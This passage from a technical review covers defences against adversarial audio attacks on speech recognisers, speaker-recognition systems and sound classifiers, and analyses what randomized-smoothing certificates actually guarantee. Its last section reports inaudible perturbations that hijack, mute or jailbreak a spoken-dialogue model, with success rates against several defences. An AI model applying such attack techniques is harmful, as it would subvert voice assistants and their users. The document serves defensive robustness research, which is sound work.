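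Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned the denoiser on fresh attacks against the combined system, leaving the recogniser unchanged. The 500-step attack produced a WER of 25%, and its transcripts had nothing in common with the attacker's sentence. On ordinary speech, the WER rose only from 4.5% to 5.7%. This is a better balance between robustness and accuracy than smoothing achieved on DeepSpeech2 or Whisper, though the systems and attacks differ. But training on one kind of attack does not guarantee robustness to another, and with changes of up to 0.1 the WER was 83%.

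Denoisers can also be attacked. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports adversarial noise that made a denoiser's output harder to understand than the original noisy recording. Adding Gaussian noise gave reasonable protection only when it was strong enough to harm the denoiser's normal performance, and the test did not include attacks designed to overcome this defence.

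### Random numerical precision

Some newer defences try to avoid the drawbacks of adding noise. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the recording unchanged and randomly varies the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic, switching among a 32-bit number format and two 16-bit formats that round numbers more coarsely. The differences are tiny, but a disturbance tuned to one format may fail in another.

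Ordinary transcripts hardly change. Whisper's WER stayed at about 2.0%, and the largest increase among the twelve English models was from 2.9% to 3.8%.

An attacker who tuned a disturbance to one format nearly always got the exact sentence in that format. When the format was chosen at random, the transcript differed from the attacker's sentence in 28% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. The attack therefore still produced the exact sentence in at least a third of cases, partly because the random choice sometimes falls on the attacker's format. A transcript that differs from the attacker's sentence may still be wrong, and Pizarro and colleagues did not measure how accurately attacked recordings were transcribed.

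Their adaptive attack minimised the average loss over all three formats, and it succeeded every time. On German speech, its disturbance was only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than that of an ordinary attack. With smoothing, attacks on DeepSpeech2 had to be 13 to 19 dB louder, although the two studies measure SNR differently. The gap arises because an attacker can test a disturbance against all three formats but not against every possible sample of Gaussian noise. The noise also hides small changes to an extent that can be calculated from the theorem.

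Disagreement between formats can also help detect attacks. Pizarro and colleagues combined it with an existing detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty. Adaptive attacks still got past the combined detectors, but against the most demanding version the SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. At those levels the disturbance is nearly as strong as the speech, or stronger, so a listener would notice it.

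### Neural audio codecs

A codec compresses a recording and reconstructs it, losing some detail. If the lost detail includes the attacker's disturbance, compression works as a defence. Neural codecs learn which detail to keep. They turn short stretches of sound into vectors and replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. A second codebook encodes the remaining error, a third encodes the error left after that, and so on. Using fewer codebooks compresses the recording more.

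*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three such codecs as a preprocessing step for Whisper's "base" version. PGD with changes of up to 0.001 raised the WER from 5% to 38%. Passing the attacked recordings through a neural codec lowered it to 9–11%, compared with 19–20% for the conventional formats Opus and MP3. A medium number of codebooks worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack.

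The attacker in this test had ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues next used the standard adaptive attack, which treats the codec as if it left the sound unchanged and averages over small random shifts. With changes of up to 0.005, it produced a WER of only about 7%. An attacker who knows about the codec and can make changes five times as large should do more damage, not less, so the low figure suggests that the attack failed to find effective changes.

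The trouble lies in choosing the nearest codebook entry. A small change to the sound usually leaves the choice as it was, then suddenly flips it, so the gradient gives no useful direction. Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the entries while computing the attack. An entry at distance d gets a weight proportional to

exp(−d²/τ)

When τ is large, many entries contribute to the average and the gradient is smooth. As the attack proceeds, τ shrinks and the average approaches the nearest entry. Prescott and colleagues always tested the finished attack on the real codec. This version of the attack caused far more errors with few or a medium number of codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of the medium setting. They don't present it as the strongest possible attack, so the codecs may be even less robust than these results show.

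The same doubt applies to part of the 2021 defence, because Olivier and Raj's attacks also treated the noise-removal filter as if it changed nothing. That may be one reason the version with noise removal appeared to resist targeted attacks best, at 5 dB. The fine-tuned version has no filter, so this shortcut does not affect its 8 dB result.

Defences built for noise on the waveform can also miss other kinds of change. Liao, Zhang and colleagues found this in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) when they altered a learned representation of the speech and turned the result back into sound.

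## Speech transcription: what can be proved about a sentence

Noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same sentence, so no sentence gets a majority and the Gaussian theorem cannot certify any of them. The transcripts may still be similar to one another. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Olivier and Raj use this similarity to replace the open question of what the system writes with a yes-or-no question.

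### A yes-or-no question about each transcript

Given a transcript t and a tolerance k, a noisy copy of the recording passes if the recogniser's output for it has a WER of at most k, measured against t. The recogniser and this test together form a base classifier with two outputs, so the theorem applies unchanged. If a share p of the noisy copies passes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and no attack within that radius can raise the WER of most of the noisy transcripts above k.

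Since t is fixed, k amounts to a number of word edits. A larger tolerance gets more "yes" answers and therefore a larger radius. Fine-tuned DeepSpeech2, for example, got 16% of words wrong in single transcripts with noise of σ = 0.02. Suppose that t is the correct text of a 20-word sentence and that each word has an independent 16% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. If the shares are known exactly, the certificates are:

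| Tolerance k | Word edits allowed | Copies within the tolerance | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 36% | none |
| 15% | 3 | 60% | 0.25σ |
| 20% | 4 | 79% | 0.82σ |
| 25% | 5 | 91% | 1.36σ |
| 30% | 6 | 97% | 1.87σ |
| 40% | 8 | 99.8% | 2.86σ |

Real errors are not independent, so actual recordings would differ from this, some widely. But the trade-off holds in general. A proof that most transcripts stay nearly perfect covers only tiny disturbances, if any.

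In a laboratory test, t can be the correct text, and the certificate then limits how wrong most of the noisy transcripts can become. A system in use doesn't have the correct text, so it would have to take t from its own output on a first batch of noisy copies and then count the answers on a fresh batch. That certificate shows only that the output is stable, so if the recogniser transcribes nearly every copy as "turn of the kitchen light", the certificate will apply to that incorrect text.

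An attacker may also have altered the recording before the system receives it. If the attacker's disturbance is smaller than the certified radius, the original recording lies within the radius too, so most of its noisy transcripts are also within k of t, and the attack has had little effect. If the disturbance is larger, the certificate shows only that the attacked recording reliably produces the attacked transcript.

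The proof also does not cover the sentence that ROVER builds by voting on each word. For example, 100 noisy copies of a five-word sentence could produce 60 transcripts with one wrong word each, which puts them within a WER of 20%, and 40 that contain all five of the attacker's words. The 60 errors could be spread evenly over the five positions, 12 at each, and each could match the attacker's word for that position. The attacker's word would then have 52 votes at every position and the correct word 48, so ROVER would return the attacker's whole sentence even though most of the transcripts were nearly right.

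Requiring more than a bare majority would rule this out. Suppose that 95% of the transcripts of a 20-word sentence have at most one wrong word and the rest are entirely wrong. The transcripts then average at most 1.95 wrong words. ROVER gets a position wrong only if at least half of the transcripts do, and each such position adds at least 0.5 to the average, so the voted sentence has at most three wrong words. With 10,000 unanimous copies, requiring 95% after the attack instead of 50% cuts the radius from 3.2σ to about 1.55σ. This argument works only if the transcripts line up word for word. Inserted and missing words complicate it because ROVER's alignment depends on all the transcripts.

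### Center smoothing

A system can guarantee something about the returned sentence itself if it chooses that sentence differently. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends randomized smoothing to any kind of output where the distance between two results can be measured. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for the noisy copies. For transcripts, a ball is the set of sentences within a given number of word edits of its centre.

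The proof uses a distance R such that, after any permitted change to the input, more than half of the outputs still lie within R of the original centre. The attacked input has its own centre, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of these outputs. The radius of this ball is at most R, because the ball of radius R around the original centre also contains at least half of them. Since one ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, they share an output. That output is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

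Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so the practical version picks the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This can double the ball's radius, which raises the certified change from 2R to 3R.

The five transcripts used earlier to illustrate ROVER show where the loss comes from. Each has one error in "turn off the kitchen light", and any two of them are two edits apart. The correct sentence is one edit from all five, so it would be the ideal centre. But no copy produced it, so the practical version must return one of the five faulty transcripts.

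To certify an input, the operator first chooses the size of disturbance to cover, ε₁. The system picks its centre from one batch of noisy copies and checks on a second batch that roughly half of the outputs fall in the ball, abstaining if they do not. It then measures how far the outputs of a third batch lie from the centre, and finds the distance R that includes a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε₁/σ)

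of them, plus a small margin for sampling error. The 0.55 is one half plus an allowance for the imperfect centre. The required share is 87% for a disturbance of σ and 98.3% for 2σ.

For a 20-word transcript, suppose that just over 87% of the noisy transcripts are within two edits of the centre. A disturbance of norm σ can then change the returned sentence by at most six edits, or 30% of its words. Olivier and Raj's approach, applied to the same counts, certifies that most noisy transcripts stay within two edits of the centre, up to a radius of 1.13σ. The guarantee about the returned sentence therefore allows three times as many edits. If that sentence had two errors before the attack, it could have up to eight afterwards.

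The proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of word edits meets both requirements, but WER does not. The transcript "turn off" has a WER of 60% against the reference "turn off the kitchen light", but swapping the two gives a WER of 150%. The simplest approach is to certify a number of edits and convert it to WER at the end.

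Counting word edits also ignores meaning, since losing "not" counts the same as losing "the". A language model could instead turn each transcript into a vector, and the system could compare the vectors' directions using cosine distance. Kumar and Goldstein show that their proof still works for this distance, but because it obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, the certified change rises from 3R to 10R. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the certificate would guarantee nothing unless nearly all of the transcripts' vectors were within 0.2 of the centre.

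Kumar and Goldstein name audio-to-text systems as one possible use, but their main experiments are on images. On photographs of faces, they certified that the box a detector draws around the face would still overlap the original box by at least 80% after any change of norm up to 0.5. They certified fifty examples in each experiment, which took one to three minutes each.

Speech would be a harder test because transcripts of noisy speech differ in many places, whereas noisy copies of a photograph tend to give almost the same box. Running time is another obstacle. The default settings use 10,000 copies to find the centre and a million to certify it, so a recogniser that processed 100 copies per second would need nearly three hours per recording. Certification for the face detector used only 10,000 copies, but the method cannot cover disturbances much above 2σ with that number. A million copies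 raise the limit to about 2.8σ.

### Certified radii and actual attacks

Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 values per second, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.04, has a norm of 0.04 × √160,000, or 16. If σ is 0.02, the heavier noise in Olivier and Raj's experiments, and the answer to the yes-or-no question is "yes" for all 10,000 noisy copies, the sampling ceiling of 3.2σ gives a certified radius of 0.064. The norm of the speech is 250 times that of a disturbance of this size, which is an SNR of 48 dB.

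The attacks in Olivier and Raj's tests were much larger. The table converts them to norms for this recording:

| Disturbance | SNR | Norm | Multiple of 0.064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest certified with 16 copies | 66 dB | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Largest certified with 10,000 copies | 48 dB | 0.064 | 1 |
| Untargeted attack on the smoothed system (34% of words wrong) | 35 dB | 0.28 | 4.4 |
| Targeted attack on the undefended system | 27 dB | 0.71 | 11 |
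| Targeted attack on the smoothed system | 8 dB | 6.4 | 100 |

Even the attack that worked on the undefended system used a disturbance eleven times the largest size the certificate covers. Smoothing forced the attacker to use a disturbance nine times larger still, but the theorem accounts for almost none of that gain. The 16 copies that the defence actually used would certify a radius of only 0.008, even if they were unanimous. These sizes suggest that Olivier and Raj would have learned little about the attacks they tested by running the certification.

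More computation would not close the gap. Certifying a norm of 0.71 with σ = 0.02 would require a radius of almost 36σ, and therefore more than 10²⁷⁰ noisy copies, all giving the same result. The alternative is to add more noise, but with 10,000 copies σ would have to be 0.22, and DeepSpeech2 was already useless at 0.1. At σ = 0.22, the noise would have more than five times the norm of the speech.

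Measured in decibels, the certificate is stronger for shorter recordings. The radius depends only on σ and the vote, so it is still 0.064 for one second of equally loud speech, whose norm is about 5. The certificate therefore covers perturbations at least 38 dB quieter than the speech, whereas for a full minute they must be at least 56 dB quieter. This makes a one-second voice command a more promising case than a dictated letter, provided the recogniser can still transcribe it through the noise.

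Language detection is also a better candidate for certification than transcription, because it has a short list of possible answers and allows an ordinary vote. The attack on this step of Whisper used a disturbance at 45 dB. For the ten-second recording, that disturbance has a norm of 0.09, which is just outside the certified radius at σ = 0.02 but inside the radius of 0.096 at σ = 0.03 if all the noisy copies agree. Nobody appears to have tested whether Whisper's language detection stays nearly unanimous with that much noise.

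### Why a limit on each value shrinks with length

Many attacks on speech limit the change to each waveform value instead of the overall norm. If an attacker changes all 160,000 values by the full amount allowed, the norm of the change is 400 times that amount. A certified radius of 0.064 therefore covers changes of up to 0.00016 per value, which is about five steps in 16-bit audio. The two limits that Żelasko and colleagues used in their attacks, 0.001 and 0.01, were about six and 62 times larger.

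Another kind of noise might seem better suited to such a limit. Uniform noise, for instance, shifts each value by a random amount within a fixed range, just as the attacker does. It turns out to be far worse. If uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, each value's range is 0.069 wide. After the attacker shifts every value by e, the original and the attacked recording can share a noisy copy only if all 160,000 values fall in the overlap of their two ranges. The shared fraction is

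(1 − e/0.069)¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰

It drops to one half when e is only 0.0000003, about 500 times less than Gaussian noise certifies.

Two theoretical papers from 2020 show that the problem has causes beyond a poor choice of noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, covers a broad class of methods that draw the noise for each value independently from the same distribution. It proves that the largest change per value that such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so another distribution could improve the result only by a constant factor.

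Small shifts add up across many values. Suppose the attacker raises every value by e. Noise of size σ hides this shift in any single value, but the average over all d values also rises by e, and the noise in that average is only σ/√d. A worst-case base classifier could use only the average and change its answer once e is a few times σ/√d. With σ = 0.02 and 160,000 values, σ/√d is 0.00005. The vote shares cannot rule out such a classifier, so the proof has to allow for it, even though a real recogniser doesn't work this way.

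Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a similar limit without requiring the noise to be independent across values. For large d, a method that uses only the vote shares cannot combine useful accuracy with certificates for changes per value well above the order of 1/√d. Noise strong enough to hide larger changes would also hide the differences between inputs that the classifier must tell apart.

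These limits apply to proofs that use only the votes. A proof that also used information about how the recogniser works could avoid them, but it would lose the method's main advantage of treating the model as a black box. Another approach is to add the noise to a representation with fewer values, such as a summary of the loudness in each frequency band over time.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) argues that a radius alone does not define a guarantee for audio, because the proof applies to whatever vector receives the noise. A radius measured in frequency bands does not guarantee anything about changes to the waveform unless someone also proves a limit on how much a waveform change can alter the values in those bands.

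Even simple preprocessing can mean that the certified radius no longer applies to the file the attacker changes. Suppose a system rescales each recording so that its largest value is 0.5, and then adds noise. The ten-second recording has a peak of 0.5 and a norm of 16. An attacker raises that one value by 1%, a change with a norm of 0.005. The system then scales the whole recording down by about 1%, which moves the vector that receives the noise by about 0.16. This is two and a half times the certified radius, although the attacker's change to the file was less than a tenth of it. Adding the noise first and rescaling each noisy copy afterwards solves the problem, because the rescaling is then part of the base classifier and the radius applies to the file that the attacker can change. The same holds for a noise-removal filter.

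### Tests for individual words

Some users need to know whether particular words are reliable, not how many errors a sentence may contain. For them, the yes-or-no question can be whether each noisy transcript contains a given word, such as "evil". If 99% of the transcripts do not contain it, then most still will not under any disturbance smaller than 2.33σ. This requires no fixed reference transcript or alignment, but the certificate covers only the presence of the word, not its position or the order of the words around it.

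Certifying many words at once raises the risk of error, because each test can be wrong. Kumar and Goldstein point to this problem in image segmentation, where a method that certifies every pixel separately often leaves some pixels undecided in large images. A sentence has far fewer words than a large image has pixels, so the problem is smaller. To keep the total risk for 20 words at one in a thousand, each test must have a risk of one in 20,000. When all 10,000 copies agree, this stricter limit lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.2σ to 3.1σ.

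In *What Was That Again?*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) present a system that tests words in a similar way. Their motivation was that an operator cannot easily tell when a recogniser is failing, because nobody has the correct transcript to compare with its output. The system first tests which words to include in the transcript and which to exclude. A ranking step, which they call a tournament, then selects the sequence of words. Ranking is necessary because the same words can form different sentences, such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

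The abstract describes the word tests as accumulating "statistical wealth", a term from a method called testing by betting. In a simple version, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that a word appears in at most half of the noisy transcripts. Each transcript with the word multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each one without it multiplies the stake by 0.5. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. Eighteen transcripts in a row with the word are enough to pass 1,000. A second, opposite bet can show that a word appears in fewer than half of the transcripts. The tester can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, whereas the usual certification procedure fixes the number of copies in advance.

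If such a test shows only that a word appears in more than half of the noisy transcripts, it proves nothing about an attacker. The Gaussian theorem then gives a radius of zero, because any disturbance, however small, might reduce the word's share to half or less. To certify a disturbance of norm σ, the test must show that the word appears in more than 84% of the transcripts. For a norm of 2σ, the threshold is 97.7%.

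Cullen and colleagues call their mechanism "certification-inspired" and report certifications for words and whole sentences. Their abstract does not give the size of disturbance these certifications cover, so it is safer to read them as evidence of stability under random noise than as proofs against an attacker.

The main results are measurements of accuracy. Across four recogniser designs, the system's largest relative reduction in WER was 55%, which would turn an error rate of 10% into 4.5%. The system also raised recall, and its confidence scores became a better guide to errors. The rank correlation between confidence and WER fell, which is an improvement because more confident transcripts should have fewer mistakes. A lower WER shows that the system transcribed the tested recordings more accurately, but it does not guarantee a limit on the damage a new attack could do.

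## Speaker recognition, sound classification and spoken dialogue

Many audio systems choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing a sentence. A voice assistant identifies one of a dozen commands, and a speaker-recognition system decides which enrolled person is talking. Such a system can classify many noisy copies of a recording and return the most common answer, so the Gaussian theorem applies without the workarounds that transcription needs. The operator has to decide where in the system to add the noise, because the certificate only covers changes made at that point.

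### Enrolled voices

Speaker identification means determining which of several known people is talking. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) applied smoothing to this task in two steps. A smoothed classifier first predicts the speaker's gender, and the system then chooses among the speakers of that gender. Having fewer candidates tends to enlarge the certified radius, but the final prediction is certified only up to the smaller of the two steps' radii.

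A classifier with one output per speaker needs retraining whenever someone new signs up. Most systems avoid this with an embedding model, a network trained to map recordings of the same person to nearby vectors and recordings of different people to distant ones. To enrol someone, the operator averages the vectors of a few of their recordings and scales the result to length one, which gives the speaker's centroid. The system assigns a new recording to the speaker with the nearest centroid, so it can recognise people who were not in the training data.

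Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, developed a certificate for speaker recognition systems. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of the waveform, compute a unit-length embedding for each copy, and average the embeddings to get g(x). The smoothed classifier returns the speaker whose centroid is nearest to g(x).

Let c₁ be the nearest centroid and c₂ a rival. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, and the distance from the average embedding to that boundary is

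d = g(x) · (c₁ − c₂) / ‖c₁ − c₂‖₂

The certified radius against this rival is

R = σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/2)

The formula has the same form as the one for votes because each copy in effect casts a fractional vote. The copy's embedding lies between −1 and 1 along the direction from c₂ to c₁, and rescaling that position gives a number between 0 and 1. The Neyman–Pearson argument applies to an average of such numbers as well as to a share of whole votes.

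Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, had instead limited how fast the average embedding can move as the input changes. That approach gives a radius of about 1.25σd, which is almost the same when d is small. The table compares the two for a recording whose noisy copies all land exactly on the right centroid:

| Angle between the two centroids | Korzh and colleagues | Pautov and colleagues |
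|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.33σ | 0.32σ |
| 60° | 0.67σ | 0.63σ |
| 90° | 1.05σ | 0.89σ |

This fits the experiments, in which Korzh and colleagues found a marginal improvement in every setting.

Both radii are small for a recording that the model recognises perfectly. With centroids at right angles, a copy that lands exactly on the correct one contributes only 0.85 of a vote. If each copy counted as a whole vote for the nearest centroid, 100,000 unanimous copies would certify a radius of 3.8σ. Korzh and colleagues also report larger radii for ordinary voting, but they prefer their own method because it doesn't need a model that outputs a probability for each speaker. Nearest-centroid voting doesn't need one either, and it works equally well for speakers who were not in the training data, so it looks like the better choice for identification.

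### Two gaps in the certificate

The printed theorem compares the nearest centroid only with the second nearest, which isn't enough because a more distant centroid can have a nearer boundary. Suppose three centroids lie on a circle at 0°, −30° and 60°, and the average embedding points to 10°. The two nearest centroids are at 0° and −30°, and the boundary between them is at −15°, which is 25° away. The boundary between the centroids at 0° and 60° is at 30°, only 20° away. For an average embedding of length close to 1, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.56σ, but the argument supports only 0.44σ. Computing the radius against every other centroid and taking the smallest fixes the error without further runs of the model.

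The other gap concerns the risk of error. The procedure estimates the distance to every centroid, and each estimate has a chance α of being wrong. With K enrolled speakers, Korzh and colleagues give the total risk as

1 − (1 − α)^(K+1)

With the default settings of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, the certificate allows a 67% chance of error, so it guarantees very little. The actual error rate is probably far lower, because the estimates use a conservative inequality. Dividing a total risk of 0.001 among all the tests would fix the problem. With 100,000 embeddings, this would increase the safety margin subtracted from ½ + d/2 only from 0.006 to 0.009.

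### Results on VoxCeleb

Korzh and colleagues tested two embedding models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, collections of speech from more than 7,000 people. By default they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each. The test recordings were three seconds long and came from the 118 speakers in VoxCeleb 2's test set.

Without smoothing, the ECAPA-TDNN model identified the speaker correctly in 95.0% of recordings, and a model from the Pyannote toolkit did so in 88.3%. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 made the embeddings somewhat less distinctive. When the models had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, the equal error rate (where the false acceptance and false rejection rates match) rose from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. Certifying one recording took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and about 30 seconds with Pyannote.

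At this noise level, the certified accuracy plots end at norms of roughly 0.004 to 0.006. Three seconds of speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.04 has a norm of about 8.8, so a radius of 0.004 covers only changes at least 67 dB quieter than the speech. Raising σ to 0.05 extended the plots to between 0.010 and 0.015 but lowered accuracy.

Certified accuracy fell as more speakers were enrolled, since each adds another possible wrong answer. Longer recordings raised it up to a point. Part of this gain comes from measuring accuracy at a fixed perturbation norm, because a perturbation of the same norm is 3.7 dB quieter relative to seven seconds of speech than to three.

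Both the smoothed and the ordinary model withstood actual attacks far larger than the certified radii. Korzh and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might bring these results closer to the certified ones. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which tested speaker recognition too, also found that smoothing worked well in practice against attacks that limit the change to each waveform value, provided the base classifier tolerated Gaussian noise. The classifier received extra training for this purpose.

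A certificate applies to one recording, so the same person's next recording may have a smaller certified radius or none. It also does not cover a cloned voice, because a clone is a new recording rather than a small change to an old one.

Korzh and colleagues add that their method cannot certify speaker verification, the task of checking whether a caller is who they claim to be. Their formula needs two centroids, and verification compares the caller with only one. But an ordinary vote would work. The system can check whether each noisy copy's embedding is close enough to the claimed speaker's centroid. If a share p of the copies fail this check, the system's refusal is safe against perturbations of size up to σΦ⁻¹(p). This certificate would be more useful than theirs to a bank that uses voices as passwords.

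### Three places to add the noise

An audio classifier seldom works on the recorded waveform directly. It may first adjust the volume, cut off extreme values, or convert the sound into log-mel features, which give the loudness in each frequency band over time on a logarithmic scale. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues compare three places to add noise:

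| Where the noise goes | Changes the certificate covers | Classifier it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Changes to the waveform | The original classifier |
| Log-mel features | Changes to the features | The part that reads the features |
| Waveform, followed by clipping or rescaling | Changes to the waveform | The classifier with the clipping or rescaling included |

All three certificates are valid, but the logarithm makes it particularly hard to convert a feature radius into a waveform radius. If an attacker adds a faint tone that raises the energy in a silent frequency band from a millionth to a ten-thousandth, the natural logarithm of that energy rises by 4.6. The same tone in a loud band would barely change the feature.

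An operator can directly compare the certified accuracies of systems with and without clipping at the same waveform radius. Clipping after the noise changes which classifier the proof covers, but not the set of permitted changes to the waveform. The paper's theory section explains this, but its discussion of the results describes clipping as changing that set.

### Speech Commands and ESC-50

Park and colleagues tested on Speech Commands, which has one-second recordings of spoken keywords in 12 classes, and ESC-50, which has five-second recordings of environmental sounds. They used a small convolutional network and 10,000 noisy copies of each recording. Their certified accuracy includes every correct answer with a radius above zero.

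| σ | Median radius, both collections | Speech Commands: certified accuracy | Speech Commands: median SNR | ESC-50: certified accuracy | ESC-50: median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 84 dB | 68.70% | 91 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 78 dB | 68.53% | 85 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 72 dB | 68.17% | 79 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 66 dB | 65.53% | 73 dB |

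Park and colleagues point out that a radius means little without the size of the signal, since the same radius of 0.007996 corresponds to 84 dB on one collection and 91 dB on the other. The 7 dB difference comes entirely from the length of the recordings. Judging by the figures, the researchers scaled every recording to an RMS amplitude of 1, so a five-second recording has √5 times the norm of a one-second one, or 7 dB more.

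The radii match because every median in the table is at the sampling ceiling of 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify. The vote was therefore unanimous for at least half of the recordings behind each median, and the medians reflect the number of copies rather than how robust the models are. If the votes stayed unanimous with 100,000 copies, the first median would rise to 0.0095 without any change to either model.

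Unanimity is less surprising because the noise was so quiet. At an RMS amplitude of 1, the recording is 34 dB louder than even the loudest noise setting, σ = 0.02. In Olivier and Raj's transcription experiments, noise with the same σ was only about 6 dB quieter than speech with an RMS of 0.04. The quiet noise also explains why certified accuracy on Speech Commands hardly changed as σ rose. To certify changes 40 dB quieter than a one-second command, σ would have to be about 0.4, making the noise only 8 dB quieter than the command. A classifier with only 12 classes might cope with that, but Park and colleagues did not test it.

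On ESC-50 at σ = 0.02, certified accuracy was 68.42% with noise added to the log-mel features and 65.53% with noise added to the waveform. On Speech Commands, it was slightly lower with noise on the features, at 91.59% against 92.10%. The feature and waveform results cover different changes and use noise in different units, since 0.02 on a logarithmic loudness scale has no fixed relation to 0.02 on a waveform.

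Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 did more harm, lowering certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 by 12 percentage points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. Park and colleagues measured the distance between the original recording and the sound that reached the classifier, relative to the size of the added noise. With clipping, this distance was 272 times the noise on Speech Commands and 231 times on ESC-50. It was about 351 times on both with peak normalization, which rescales the sound to a set maximum.

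These ratios mostly measure damage to the recordings themselves. Sound with an RMS amplitude of 1 often exceeds ±1, so clipping removes much of it even without noise. On Speech Commands, the change is about two thirds of the recording's norm. The ratio is large because this change is divided by a tiny amount of noise, and at σ = 0.02 it would be about 34 instead of 272. The peak-normalization ratio of 351 is also hard to reconcile with the printed formula, which restores the recording's original peak, because such light noise hardly alters that peak. The ratio makes sense only if the software scaled the sound to a much lower peak. An operator could avoid most of this damage by scaling recordings to fit the permitted range before adding noise.

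Park and colleagues recommend first deciding which disturbances the system must tolerate, then adding noise where those disturbances occur. A paper should state what vector the certificate covers, where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, what processing follows the noise, and the radius both in raw units and relative to the signal. Korzh and colleagues meet part of this standard. They added noise to the waveform for both models, even though ECAPA-TDNN reads a spectrogram, so the two sets of radii refer to the same kind of change. But they do not give the radii relative to the loudness of the speech. Given how Park and colleagues' medians arose, papers should also report the number of noisy copies and how many inputs reached the ceiling.

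### Shaped noise for a spoken-dialogue model

A speech-to-speech dialogue model takes in audio and replies in audio, without a separate transcript that a filter could check. Full-duplex models such as Moshi listen and speak at the same time, so an attacker can target them at any time. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, attacked and defended a seven-billion-parameter model of this type.

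The attacker adds sound that the user's speech should mask. A budget of 0 dB allows the added sound to reach the calculated limit of audibility in every frequency band, and −20 dB allows a tenth of that amplitude. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen reply (hijack), fall silent (mute) or comply with a harmful request (jailbreak).

The defence, PALS, works inside the model's audio codec, whose encoder turns each second of sound into 12.5 latent vectors of 512 numbers. During training, PALS adds Gaussian noise to these vectors before the codec replaces them with codebook entries. For each entry in the first codebook, Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how the vectors assigned to it spread around it. They gave the noise nearly the same covariance, so that it is strongest in the directions where the vectors vary most. An attack has to push vectors across the boundaries between entries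 to change the chosen codes, and the researchers expect it to do so mainly along these directions.

PALS also adds noise to the waveform, shaped to follow the masking limit, and trains the model to give similar outputs with and without both kinds of noise. The trained model, PALS-Train, then runs without any added noise. These are the attack success rates at 0 dB, with an automatic score for the quality of the model's speech:

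| Defence | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 3.91 |
| Training with ordinary Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 3.78 |
| Smoothing the waveform | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 3.62 |
| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 3.70 |
| PALS-Train | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 3.82 |

The shape of the noise accounts for some of the improvement. The hijack rate was 13.6% when the latent noise was equally strong in every direction, and 14.9% without the waveform noise. The attacks had full access to the model and restarted five times, but they used a gradient shortcut that treats the choice of codebook entry as if it changed nothing. Prescott and colleagues found that this shortcut can miss effective attacks on codecs, so the true rates may be higher.

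### Why the noise must keep its shape

A separate version of the system, PALS-Certify, provides the certificate by adding latent noise 1,000 times and taking a vote. A language model sorts the replies into nine classes, so the certificate covers the class of the reply but not its wording.

The Gaussian theorem compares two clouds of noisy copies that are identical except for a shift. In PALS-Train, the noise depends on the nearest codebook entry. An attack that moves a latent vector into another entry's region also changes the shape of its cloud, and the theorem no longer applies. PALS-Certify therefore uses one covariance, Σ, for the original and every altered version. Stretching and squeezing the axes then turns the shaped noise into ordinary round noise, and the usual theorem applies. Converted back to the original axes, the condition on a latent change δ is

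‖Σ^(−1/2) δ‖₂ < σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The certified region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions where the noise is stronger. For example, if there were only two directions and Σ had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.75 in them, a radius of 0.5 would cover a change of 0.6 in the first direction and 0.375 in the second. PALS keeps the total variance fixed, so strengthening the noise in one direction weakens it in another.

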